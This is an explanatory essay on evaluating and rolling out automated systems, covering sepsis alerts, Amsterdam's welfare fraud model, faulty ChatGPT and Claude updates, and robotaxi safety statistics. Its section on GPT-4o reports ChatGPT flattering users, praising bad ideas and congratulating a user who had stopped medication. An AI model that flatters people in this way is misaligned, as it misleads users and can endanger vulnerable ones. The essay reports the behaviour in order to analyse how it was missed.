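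Over the next five months, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues used a statistical model of earlier trends to estimate that 11.4% would have died without the alert, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 lives. But mortality before the alert had been 10.3%, so the observed fall was only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated benefit depends on the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals. Both departments introduced the alert, so there was no comparison group from the same months. Five months is also too short to show whether nurses would keep responding.

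The evidence for TREWS, an alert that Johns Hopkins researchers developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors, comes from 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), after adjustment for other patient differences. The model had flagged patients in both groups, so this comparison is about how quickly staff responded. Clinicians might respond faster on quiet shifts or to patients with more obvious symptoms, and those patients might do better anyway. The study therefore supports responding quickly to a good alert, but gives weaker evidence about how many lives a hospital would save by installing one.

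There is also some evidence that Epic's own model helps patients. Boussina and colleagues mention a small randomized trial at a single centre, in which patients whose care included Epic's score spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital. As of their 2024 article, nobody had shown that this result held elsewhere. If the result is correct, a model that ranks patients poorly can still help when staff respond well to it. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not set out to measure version 2's effect on deaths, and they call for research that does.

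## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Smart Check was a model meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. Amsterdam took far more care over it than the many American hospitals that switched on a sepsis alert without first checking it on their own patients. City staff tested Smart Check on nearly a year of real applications, found a bias against people with a migration background, and corrected most of it. When they used the model on live applications in 2023, bias appeared in the opposite direction, and the city abandoned the project.

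### What the city wanted and what it built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can refer it for investigation. Investigators may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the initial review. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists who obtained the model, officials hoped to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of the applications they did investigate, avoid bias and outperform caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a related news story, adds that the city forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

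Officials had in mind a recent scandal in which the Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check calculated a score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnic background. They knew this might not be enough, since the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned that removing a sensitive characteristic often leaves the skewed results in place.

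The designers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled more than half of them "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, that a model trained on such labels can learn to repeat the decisions behind them. At the Dutch student finance agency, for example, staff choosing by hand had picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students.

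### A trial without consequences

The city first tried the model on applications filed between April 26, 2021 and March 28, 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications to see which flags were right, and their findings did not affect the applicants. This was close to a silent trial, except that the applications were no longer new.

To judge fairness, the city compared groups by their false positive share, the percentage of everyone in a group who was wrongly flagged. An alternative is the false discovery rate, the percentage of a group's flagged members who were wrongly flagged. The city preferred the first because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and it thought the second put too much weight on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports calculated both for the original model.

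| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, as a share of the group** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **False positive share** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **False discovery rate** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model treated non-Dutch applicants worse than Dutch ones, because it was about 30% more likely to flag them wrongly. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistaken, was higher for Dutch applicants, so the model treated them worse by that measure.

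The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which the Pulitzer Center describes as an important check that organizations rarely make before deployment. The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

The data team then reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. A model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to associate high scores with features that are common among non-Western applicants. The correction removed most of the gap in false positive shares between Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers.

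Before the pilot, the city wrote in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the national Algorithm Register that it expected the model to treat groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic, choose applications for investigation better than staff did, and cause fewer unnecessary investigations.

### Why fixing one measure can worsen another

The two fairness measures conflict when the groups differ in how many applications deserve investigation. Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 applications, and 100 from A and 200 from B deserve investigation. In each group, the original model catches half of these, and half of its flags are wrong. The city then adjusts the model to flag more applications from A and fewer from B until the false positive shares match.

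| | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct flags** | 50 | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| **Wrong flags** | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| **False positive share** | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| **False discovery rate** | 50% | 50% | 56% | 45% |

Before the adjustment, a flag was equally likely to be right in both groups, but people in B were twice as likely to face a needless investigation. Afterwards, that risk was the same for both groups, but a flag was more likely to be wrong for someone in A.

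This is because the false positive share equals the share of the group flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. If both measures match and some flags are wrong, the model must flag the same share of each group, and its flags must be right equally often. It must therefore catch the same number of genuine cases in A and B, although B has twice as many. If it caught 60 in each, for example, it would catch 60% of the cases in A but only 30% of those in B.

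Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates this kind of trade-off when it calls it mathematically guaranteed, because a more accurate model can narrow both gaps, and a perfect one would flag no one wrongly. But reweighting adds no new information about who has made a mistake. In Amsterdam, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially as the city closed the gap it had chosen to reduce.

The original model wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the reweighting that helped another group widened this difference. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not cover whether applicants had children.

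### The live pilot

The pilot started in June 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or in April according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, and ended that August. The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, according to *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025), which draws on the city's final evaluation. Applicants could opt out, but none did. Staff checked each flagged application before deciding whether to pass it to an enforcement specialist.

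This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. In late November, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

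The city's own evaluation was more favorable to the model. According to summaries by Çapkurt and openresearch.amsterdam, the model chose applications more effectively than the manual process had, but the city could not tell whether it discriminated. The two accounts may differ because one counted mistakes before staff filtered the model's flags and the other counted them afterward, when there would be fewer. Çapkurt, vice-chair of Amsterdam's personal data commission, criticizes the city's reason for stopping, which was that it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt argues that nobody can ever rule it out, so the city should have decided how much bias was acceptable.

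### Which explanations fit

The rise in investigations has a likely cause that the city could have found on paper. A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive gives scores that are far too high for a population in which few are. If the two populations differ only in how common such cases are, the correction is:

true odds = odds implied by the score × (odds in the population ÷ odds in the training data)

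A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. The training odds were about 1, but a 7% rate corresponds to odds of 0.075. Adjusting for this lower rate gives odds of about 0.096, so an application that just crossed the threshold had about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. To raise this to 56%, the city would have had to set the threshold near 0.94. The calculation is rough, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged rather than the share that had problems. But it fits the pilot, in which the model flagged 26% of applications.

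Lighthouse Reports likewise concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations. It is less clear whether the model would then have beaten the caseworkers, because the original version was weak at telling good applications from bad ones. The published rates imply that it flagged 44% of the Dutch applicants who deserved investigation and 26% of those who did not.

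The threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, but chance might. If half the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22% difference would mean that about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. The 95% confidence interval would range from women being 6% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to women being 57% more likely. The city also compared several groups, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance. Weerts warns that rates for small groups are unreliable, but adds that statistical significance alone does not make a difference important.

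The city would have needed about 5,500 applications, three and a half times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to roughly that number.

Distribution shift is also possible. The people who applied in 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021 and 2022, and both groups differed from the investigated people in the training data. Reweighting had balanced the model's errors for one set of people, so the errors could become unbalanced for a later set with different assets or housing histories, even if the model stayed the same. The city could test this fairly easily by comparing the 15 inputs across the two periods. Without that comparison, distribution shift remains a reasonable guess.

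The staff's work had also changed. In the trial, experts rechecked applications knowing that their findings would have no consequences. In the pilot, staff made decisions about real applicants, using a checklist to judge whether the model's three most important data points clearly suggested a problem. The city had processes for improving these instructions during the pilot, partly so that staff would miss fewer cases. The standard for "worth investigating" may therefore have shifted between the trial and the pilot.

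Such a shift could even produce the reversal. A flag counts as wrong only if staff later decide that the application was fine. If staff were biased against non-Dutch applicants and found fault with them more readily, fewer flags on those applicants would count as wrong, and the model would appear biased against Dutch applicants. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the city's fairness measure could not have detected it.

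The low threshold best explains the extra investigations. The sample is too small to show that the reversal in bias was lasting, and the available figures cannot distinguish the effect of a change in applicants from that of a change in staff.

### The missing comparison group

The city could have told some of these explanations apart if caseworkers had kept screening applications the old way during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. Çapkurt's description supports Lighthouse Reports, because staff reviewed applications after the model had flagged them and could see its reasons. That review is a useful safeguard, but it does not show which applications caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

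The city had earlier measurements of caseworkers, but they came from different months and different applicants. If caseworkers in the summer of 2023 would have wrongly flagged women 30% more often than men, the model's 22% was an improvement, but if they would have done so only 5% more often, the model made things worse. The city could not tell from the pilot which was true, so its most important question, whether to keep the old process or replace it, remained unanswered.

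A simple remedy would have been to assign each application at random to the model or a caseworker, and to have investigators judge the flagged applications without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had flagged them. Any change in the applicants or in the investigators' standards would then have affected both groups equally. But with only 1,582 applications, each group would have been small. The city could have learned more from the same applications by having the model and a caseworker screen every one independently, because differences between applicants would then have cancelled out.

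Neither design counts the bad applications that both the model and the caseworker miss. To count them, investigators must also examine a random sample of unflagged applications. That means investigating people whom nobody suspects, which is the harm the city was trying to reduce. A short review of the documents, without a home visit or any effect on payment, would limit the harm but might miss some mistakes.

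When the pilot ended, Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias against women and Dutch nationals it had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that going back was also a decision, though the city had hardly treated it as one. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

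### What the welfare recipients' council had said

City staff presented the plan in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, more than a year before the pilot, the council asked the city to stop. It objected that using age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the city was using personal data without enough transparency or democratic control, and that screening every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte had all approved it.

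The council's letter was partly right as a forecast. The bias it described came from variables that the city then removed, and the council did not foresee that the model would wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often. Its point about the 3% was more accurate than the city seems to have realized. The council was making an argument about rights, but bad applications were also so rare that a threshold of 0.56 flagged too many people.

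Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting might reduce bias against migrants overall while leaving it in place for smaller groups, such as migrant women, where it would be hard to detect. The pilot was too small to test this. The unnoticed effect on parents was a similar problem in a group the city had not thought to check.

Much of the council's objection did not depend on the model's performance. Its members would have thought it wrong to profile every applicant even if the pilot had found no bias. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, complained that elected representatives heard about the project only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years. By then staff had measured the model's errors in detail, but the city council had not yet debated whether to profile welfare applicants.

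## Faulty model updates at OpenAI and Anthropic

Amsterdam's pilot was small and lacked a comparison group, problems that companies running chatbots rarely have. They can give a new version to a random sample of users, compare it with the old one within days, and withdraw it in about a day. OpenAI had these advantages in April 2025 and still released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Later that year, faults in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models degraded some of their answers for weeks before the company found the causes.

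### The checks on the GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the April update. Engineers made many candidate versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and compared those in an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions of a product. The winner then went to a team of expert testers.

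OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks. The table combines its account with what employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Offline evaluations** | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| **Safety evaluations** | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
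| **Small A/B test** | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| **Expert testing** | Staff judged how the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |

None of the scores measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The omission is hard to excuse. As Fortune pointed out, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, already said that they should not flatter users. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) links to two public sets of test questions.

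### How harmless changes could add up to flattery

In the last phase of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

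Suppose, for example, that the rewards favour a candid answer over a flattering one by three points, and each of two changes shifts the balance two points towards flattery. With either change alone, the candid answer still leads by one point, so training continues to favour it, and engineers testing each change separately would see little wrong. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by one point, and training pushes the model towards it.

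But the combination of changes does not explain why OpenAI missed the problem. The company also evaluated the finished model with all the changes included, and a test for sycophancy at that point could have caught the flattery whatever its cause.

It is also unclear how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams blamed one factor, giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer who said that the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) also had unintended effects. Retraining the model with one change removed at a time would help separate these causes, but OpenAI's account includes no such results.

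### Why the ratings could not reveal it

A user may give a thumbs-up because an answer was right or because it praised a poor plan. If people on average enjoy some flattery, an update that flatters more will get better ratings. A larger A/B test would have measured this preference more precisely without showing that anything was wrong. OpenAI had also used the same kind of rating in training, so the A/B test was not an independent check.

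*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Two remedies don't depend on whether the user was pleased. One is to have someone else rate the answer. The other is to show the model the same business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare its assessments.

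A rise in daily visits is similarly poor evidence that an update is good for people. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may use a chatbot more.

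The A/B testers had liked the update, yet public complaints began as soon as everyone had it, probably because people now compared answers and tried deliberately bad ideas. A single encouraging answer can seem merely kind, and the flattery becomes obvious only when every idea gets the same praise. When one user asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Some answers were also dangerous. Georgetown Law cites a case in which ChatGPT congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls.

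### The decision to launch

Before the launch, OpenAI considered whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the testing team had set up a Slack channel before the launch to discuss the model's sycophancy.

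Nobody has published how often the same testers had worried about updates that turned out fine. Lambert writes that models often feel odd, that it is hard to say exactly what is off about them, and that researchers naturally trust what they can measure. OpenAI therefore had some reason to discount the testers' doubts, but little reason to hurry. A delay of a few days would have let the testers write questions based on their doubts and compare the old and new models' answers.

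Commercial pressure may also have played a part. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Lambert attributes the episode to error rather than a plan to keep people hooked, and says that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading laboratories aren't thinking about retention. Both accounts can be right, because even if engineers don't think about retention when they train candidate models, the process selects for it if managers choose the candidate that brings users back most often.

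### Four days of the update and a much longer problem

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. By Sunday the model was clearly not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Many hospitals had responded far more slowly to the findings about Epic's first sepsis model.

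But the rollback restored a version from late March that was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. At the time, OpenAI was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress.

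Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The four-day update cannot explain the crises that began in March or in the summer. The cases suggest that the flattery people noticed within two days was the most visible part of a slower problem, though they do not prove that the chatbot caused each crisis.

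In August 2025, OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default. Fortune (2026) reports that the company scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for February 13, 2026, when about 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Some of them protested that the newer model did not understand them as well. A newspaper report that Low (2025) reposted says that training on user feedback had noticeably raised the number of daily users, and that Altman hoped to keep this benefit without the worst effects.

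### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

In 2025, errors in the software surrounding Anthropic's Claude models, which run on three kinds of chip, degraded their answers. The models themselves had not changed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the errors.

The first fault began on August 5 and sent some short requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long documents. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the fault far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

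The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.

The third fault had a longer history. Claude writes in small pieces of text called tokens and picks each one from the most probable candidates. A fast, approximate method of finding those candidates sometimes dropped the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden this fault. In late August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The case fits Cook's account of complex systems.

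The first fault looks more serious when measured by users affected than by requests affected. While it was still investigating, Anthropic wrote in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Both figures can be true because one person may send many messages. If 1% of messages were misrouted at random, someone who sent 36 would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the errors were concentrated among some users, who were affected much more than average.

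### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the fault began, and finished deploying the correction to all platforms on September 18. It reversed the second fault after eight days. The third took about ten days to fix in one model and 18 in another, where engineers recognized the problems from user reports.

Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released them first to small "canary" groups. It gives several reasons why this was not enough. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so it can still complete a task after making one. The evaluations were also noisy, and the third fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on.

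A rough calculation suggests that noise can explain only part of the delay. Suppose Claude normally solves 80% of 500 test tasks, but succeeds half as often on tasks sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of tasks are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.3 points, much less than the typical random variation of 1.8 points. If 16% are misrouted, it falls by 6.4 points, which engineers should usually notice. Noise could therefore have hidden the fault for its first 24 days, but probably not at its peak. To catch it then, a test would have had to run at the right time and through the same routing as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

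A simple test, such as an automatic search for Thai characters in English answers, could have caught at least one of the faults. Anthropic added a check for unexpected characters afterwards. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who complained that the company seemed to lack ordinary automated tests for the third fault and was relying on more evaluations instead.

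Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. The company could not distinguish the earliest complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but began investigating in late August as they became more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some people suspected the company of deliberately limiting quality. Anthropic acknowledged the decline but denied that it was deliberate.

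### A similar episode in 2026

Something similar happened at Anthropic the following spring. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes user complaints about Claude Code that varied with when people used it and which features they relied on. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reports that a senior director at the chipmaker AMD wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the models.

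On March 4, Anthropic reduced how long Claude Code reasoned by default, because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Based on its tests, Anthropic predicted slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. That prediction may have been accurate, but Anthropic misjudged whether users cared more about quality or speed. It first responded to complaints by making the setting easier to find, but most users stayed with the default. Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.

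The second change, on March 26, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every later turn, so Claude increasingly lacked the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug. An unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most sessions, and an internal experiment made it harder to reproduce. The company fixed it after 15 days.

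The third was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic introduced it on April 16, after weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. They removed the instruction on April 20.

Anthropic's 2025 faults were in the systems that run its models. Those systems worked properly in 2026, when the new faults were in Claude Code and related products. Anthropic had promised better evaluations in 2025 and had improved its defences against the earlier kind of fault, so the new faults do not prove that those reforms failed.

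User feedback was far more useful to Anthropic than to OpenAI. A programmer quickly notices when code does not run, but someone told that a weak plan is brilliant may not discover its flaws for months. Complaints also describe what went wrong, which a count of thumbs-up ratings does not.

### Three conditions for a staged rollout to catch a fault

A staged rollout can stop a fault from reaching everyone only if someone measures the harm, the harm appears before the stage ends, and someone has the authority to stop the rollout. The table applies these three conditions to the main faults.

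| Fault | Harm measured | Appears within an early stage | Authority to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o's flattery** | No, though testers sensed it | Yes | Yes, but managers chose to launch |
| **Emotional dependence on ChatGPT** | No | Unlikely, as it may take weeks | Yes, but nobody had the evidence |
| **Claude requests sent to wrong servers** | Too imprecisely | Yes, in 0.8% of requests | Yes, once engineers found the cause |
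| **Claude Code's shorter reasoning** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic waited 34 days |
| **Claude Code's lost reasoning** | No | Only after an hour's idleness | Yes, once engineers found the cause |

Measurement failed most often. The routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests for 24 days, roughly the size and length of a cautious first rollout stage, and Anthropic learned nothing from it. A slower rollout would not have helped without a better measure. For GPT-4o too, a month-long A/B test using the same ratings would probably have favoured the same version.

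Time matters more for harms that build up gradually. OpenAI's rollout reached all users in about a day, too short a time for anyone to become dependent on the new version, let alone for staff to notice. Even a stage of several weeks might not be long enough. Rare faults need a great deal of use as well as time to appear, as experience with robotaxis has shown.

Both companies could undo a change quickly, but this helped Anthropic little until its engineers knew which change to undo. Keeping a small random group of users on the old version for a few weeks would help show whether the latest change caused a problem.

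At OpenAI, the testers could object but not stop the launch. The company has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test looks good, and to add sycophancy to its evaluations. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that outsiders had no way to verify such changes. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end. A manager with such a target will find it harder to hold back a version that users like.

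Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any change that might make Claude Code less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change runs for a while before wider release. It also said more of its staff would use exactly the version the public gets. The lost-reasoning bug shows why both measures are necessary, since staff could have used their own version for months without seeing it.

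## Robotaxis on public roads

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, have had a much slower staged rollout than any chatbot. Their operators have added cities and types of road over several years, and they know almost exactly how far their cars have driven. Anyone can use that mileage to calculate how much a clean record proves. Waymo, the largest American operator, has a good injury record, but particular faults have repeatedly surprised it, and two of its fixes may not have worked.

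### How much driving shows that a failure is rare

Suppose a car has driven *n* miles without a particular failure. If the failure has probability *p* in each mile, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, analysts reject any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest value they cannot reject therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

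Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three: no failures in *n* trials puts the rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The table extends the calculation to less serious outcomes. Its last column uses Waymo's pace in October 2025, which was about two million miles a week according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator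 of vehicle safety.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time at two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reported crash** | 190 | 1.6 million | Under a week |
| **Reported injury** | 77 | 3.9 million | Two weeks |
| **Death** | 1.09 | 275 million | 2.6 years |

These are minimums, because they assume a perfect record. One death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second raises it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, recording about 96 deaths, to measure its death rate to within 20%. They concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

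This makes it hard for regulators to decide when to allow driverless cars on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that allowing them early might help them improve faster and save more lives, but that a backlash after a bad crash could stop the industry. Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that companies in California must test light vehicles for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy them. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below 6,000 per 100 million miles, about 32 times the human rate. Tests of this length can expose a car that drives badly, but they cannot distinguish an average driver from an excellent one.

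The same arithmetic applies to any staged rollout. Suppose a new system causes a certain harm once in every 10,000 uses.

| Uses so far | Chance that the harm has occurred at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

If a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses, a company that pauses after 1,000 uses and sees no harm has ruled out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the true rate. If users report only one case in ten, the company needs 300,000 uses instead of 30,000 for a 95% chance of hearing about the harm.

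### When earlier miles stop counting

The rule of three assumes that the chance of failure is the same in every mile, that one failure does not make another more likely, and that somebody records every failure. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes the software-reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who says that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

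A software update changes the system. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025. The next month, the company released an update that made some of them drive past stopped school buses. The earlier miles could not have revealed this fault, because the cars had driven them with different software. Restarting the count after every release, as the assumption literally requires, would be too strict, since most of the software stays the same and a long record of good braking is still informative. But an analyst who uses the earlier miles has to judge which behaviour an update leaves unchanged. This is hard because a change in one part of the system can cause a fault in another, as it did with the school buses.

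A company driving two million miles a week also could not finish a 275-million-mile test of one version before replacing it. It can show that a version causes few injuries while that version is still in use, but it will probably learn the death rate only as an average over many versions.

When a robotaxi service enters a new city, the software may be identical, but the streets, the weather and other people's driving are different. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which Waymo's cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. A million miles of driving in dry weather would provide almost no information about this fault. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA says these changes reached every affected car by April 20, 2026.

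### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had driven about five million miles without human drivers by the autumn of 2023. On the evening of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing Market Street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

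Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after a minor collision, which is sensible when a car has clipped another vehicle and is blocking traffic. This time the software classified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that a person was under the car. When Cruise recalled its 950 cars that November to change this behaviour, it estimated that a similarly serious collision could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles was between 5% and 39%. Cruise would have needed to drive between 30 million and 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing one.

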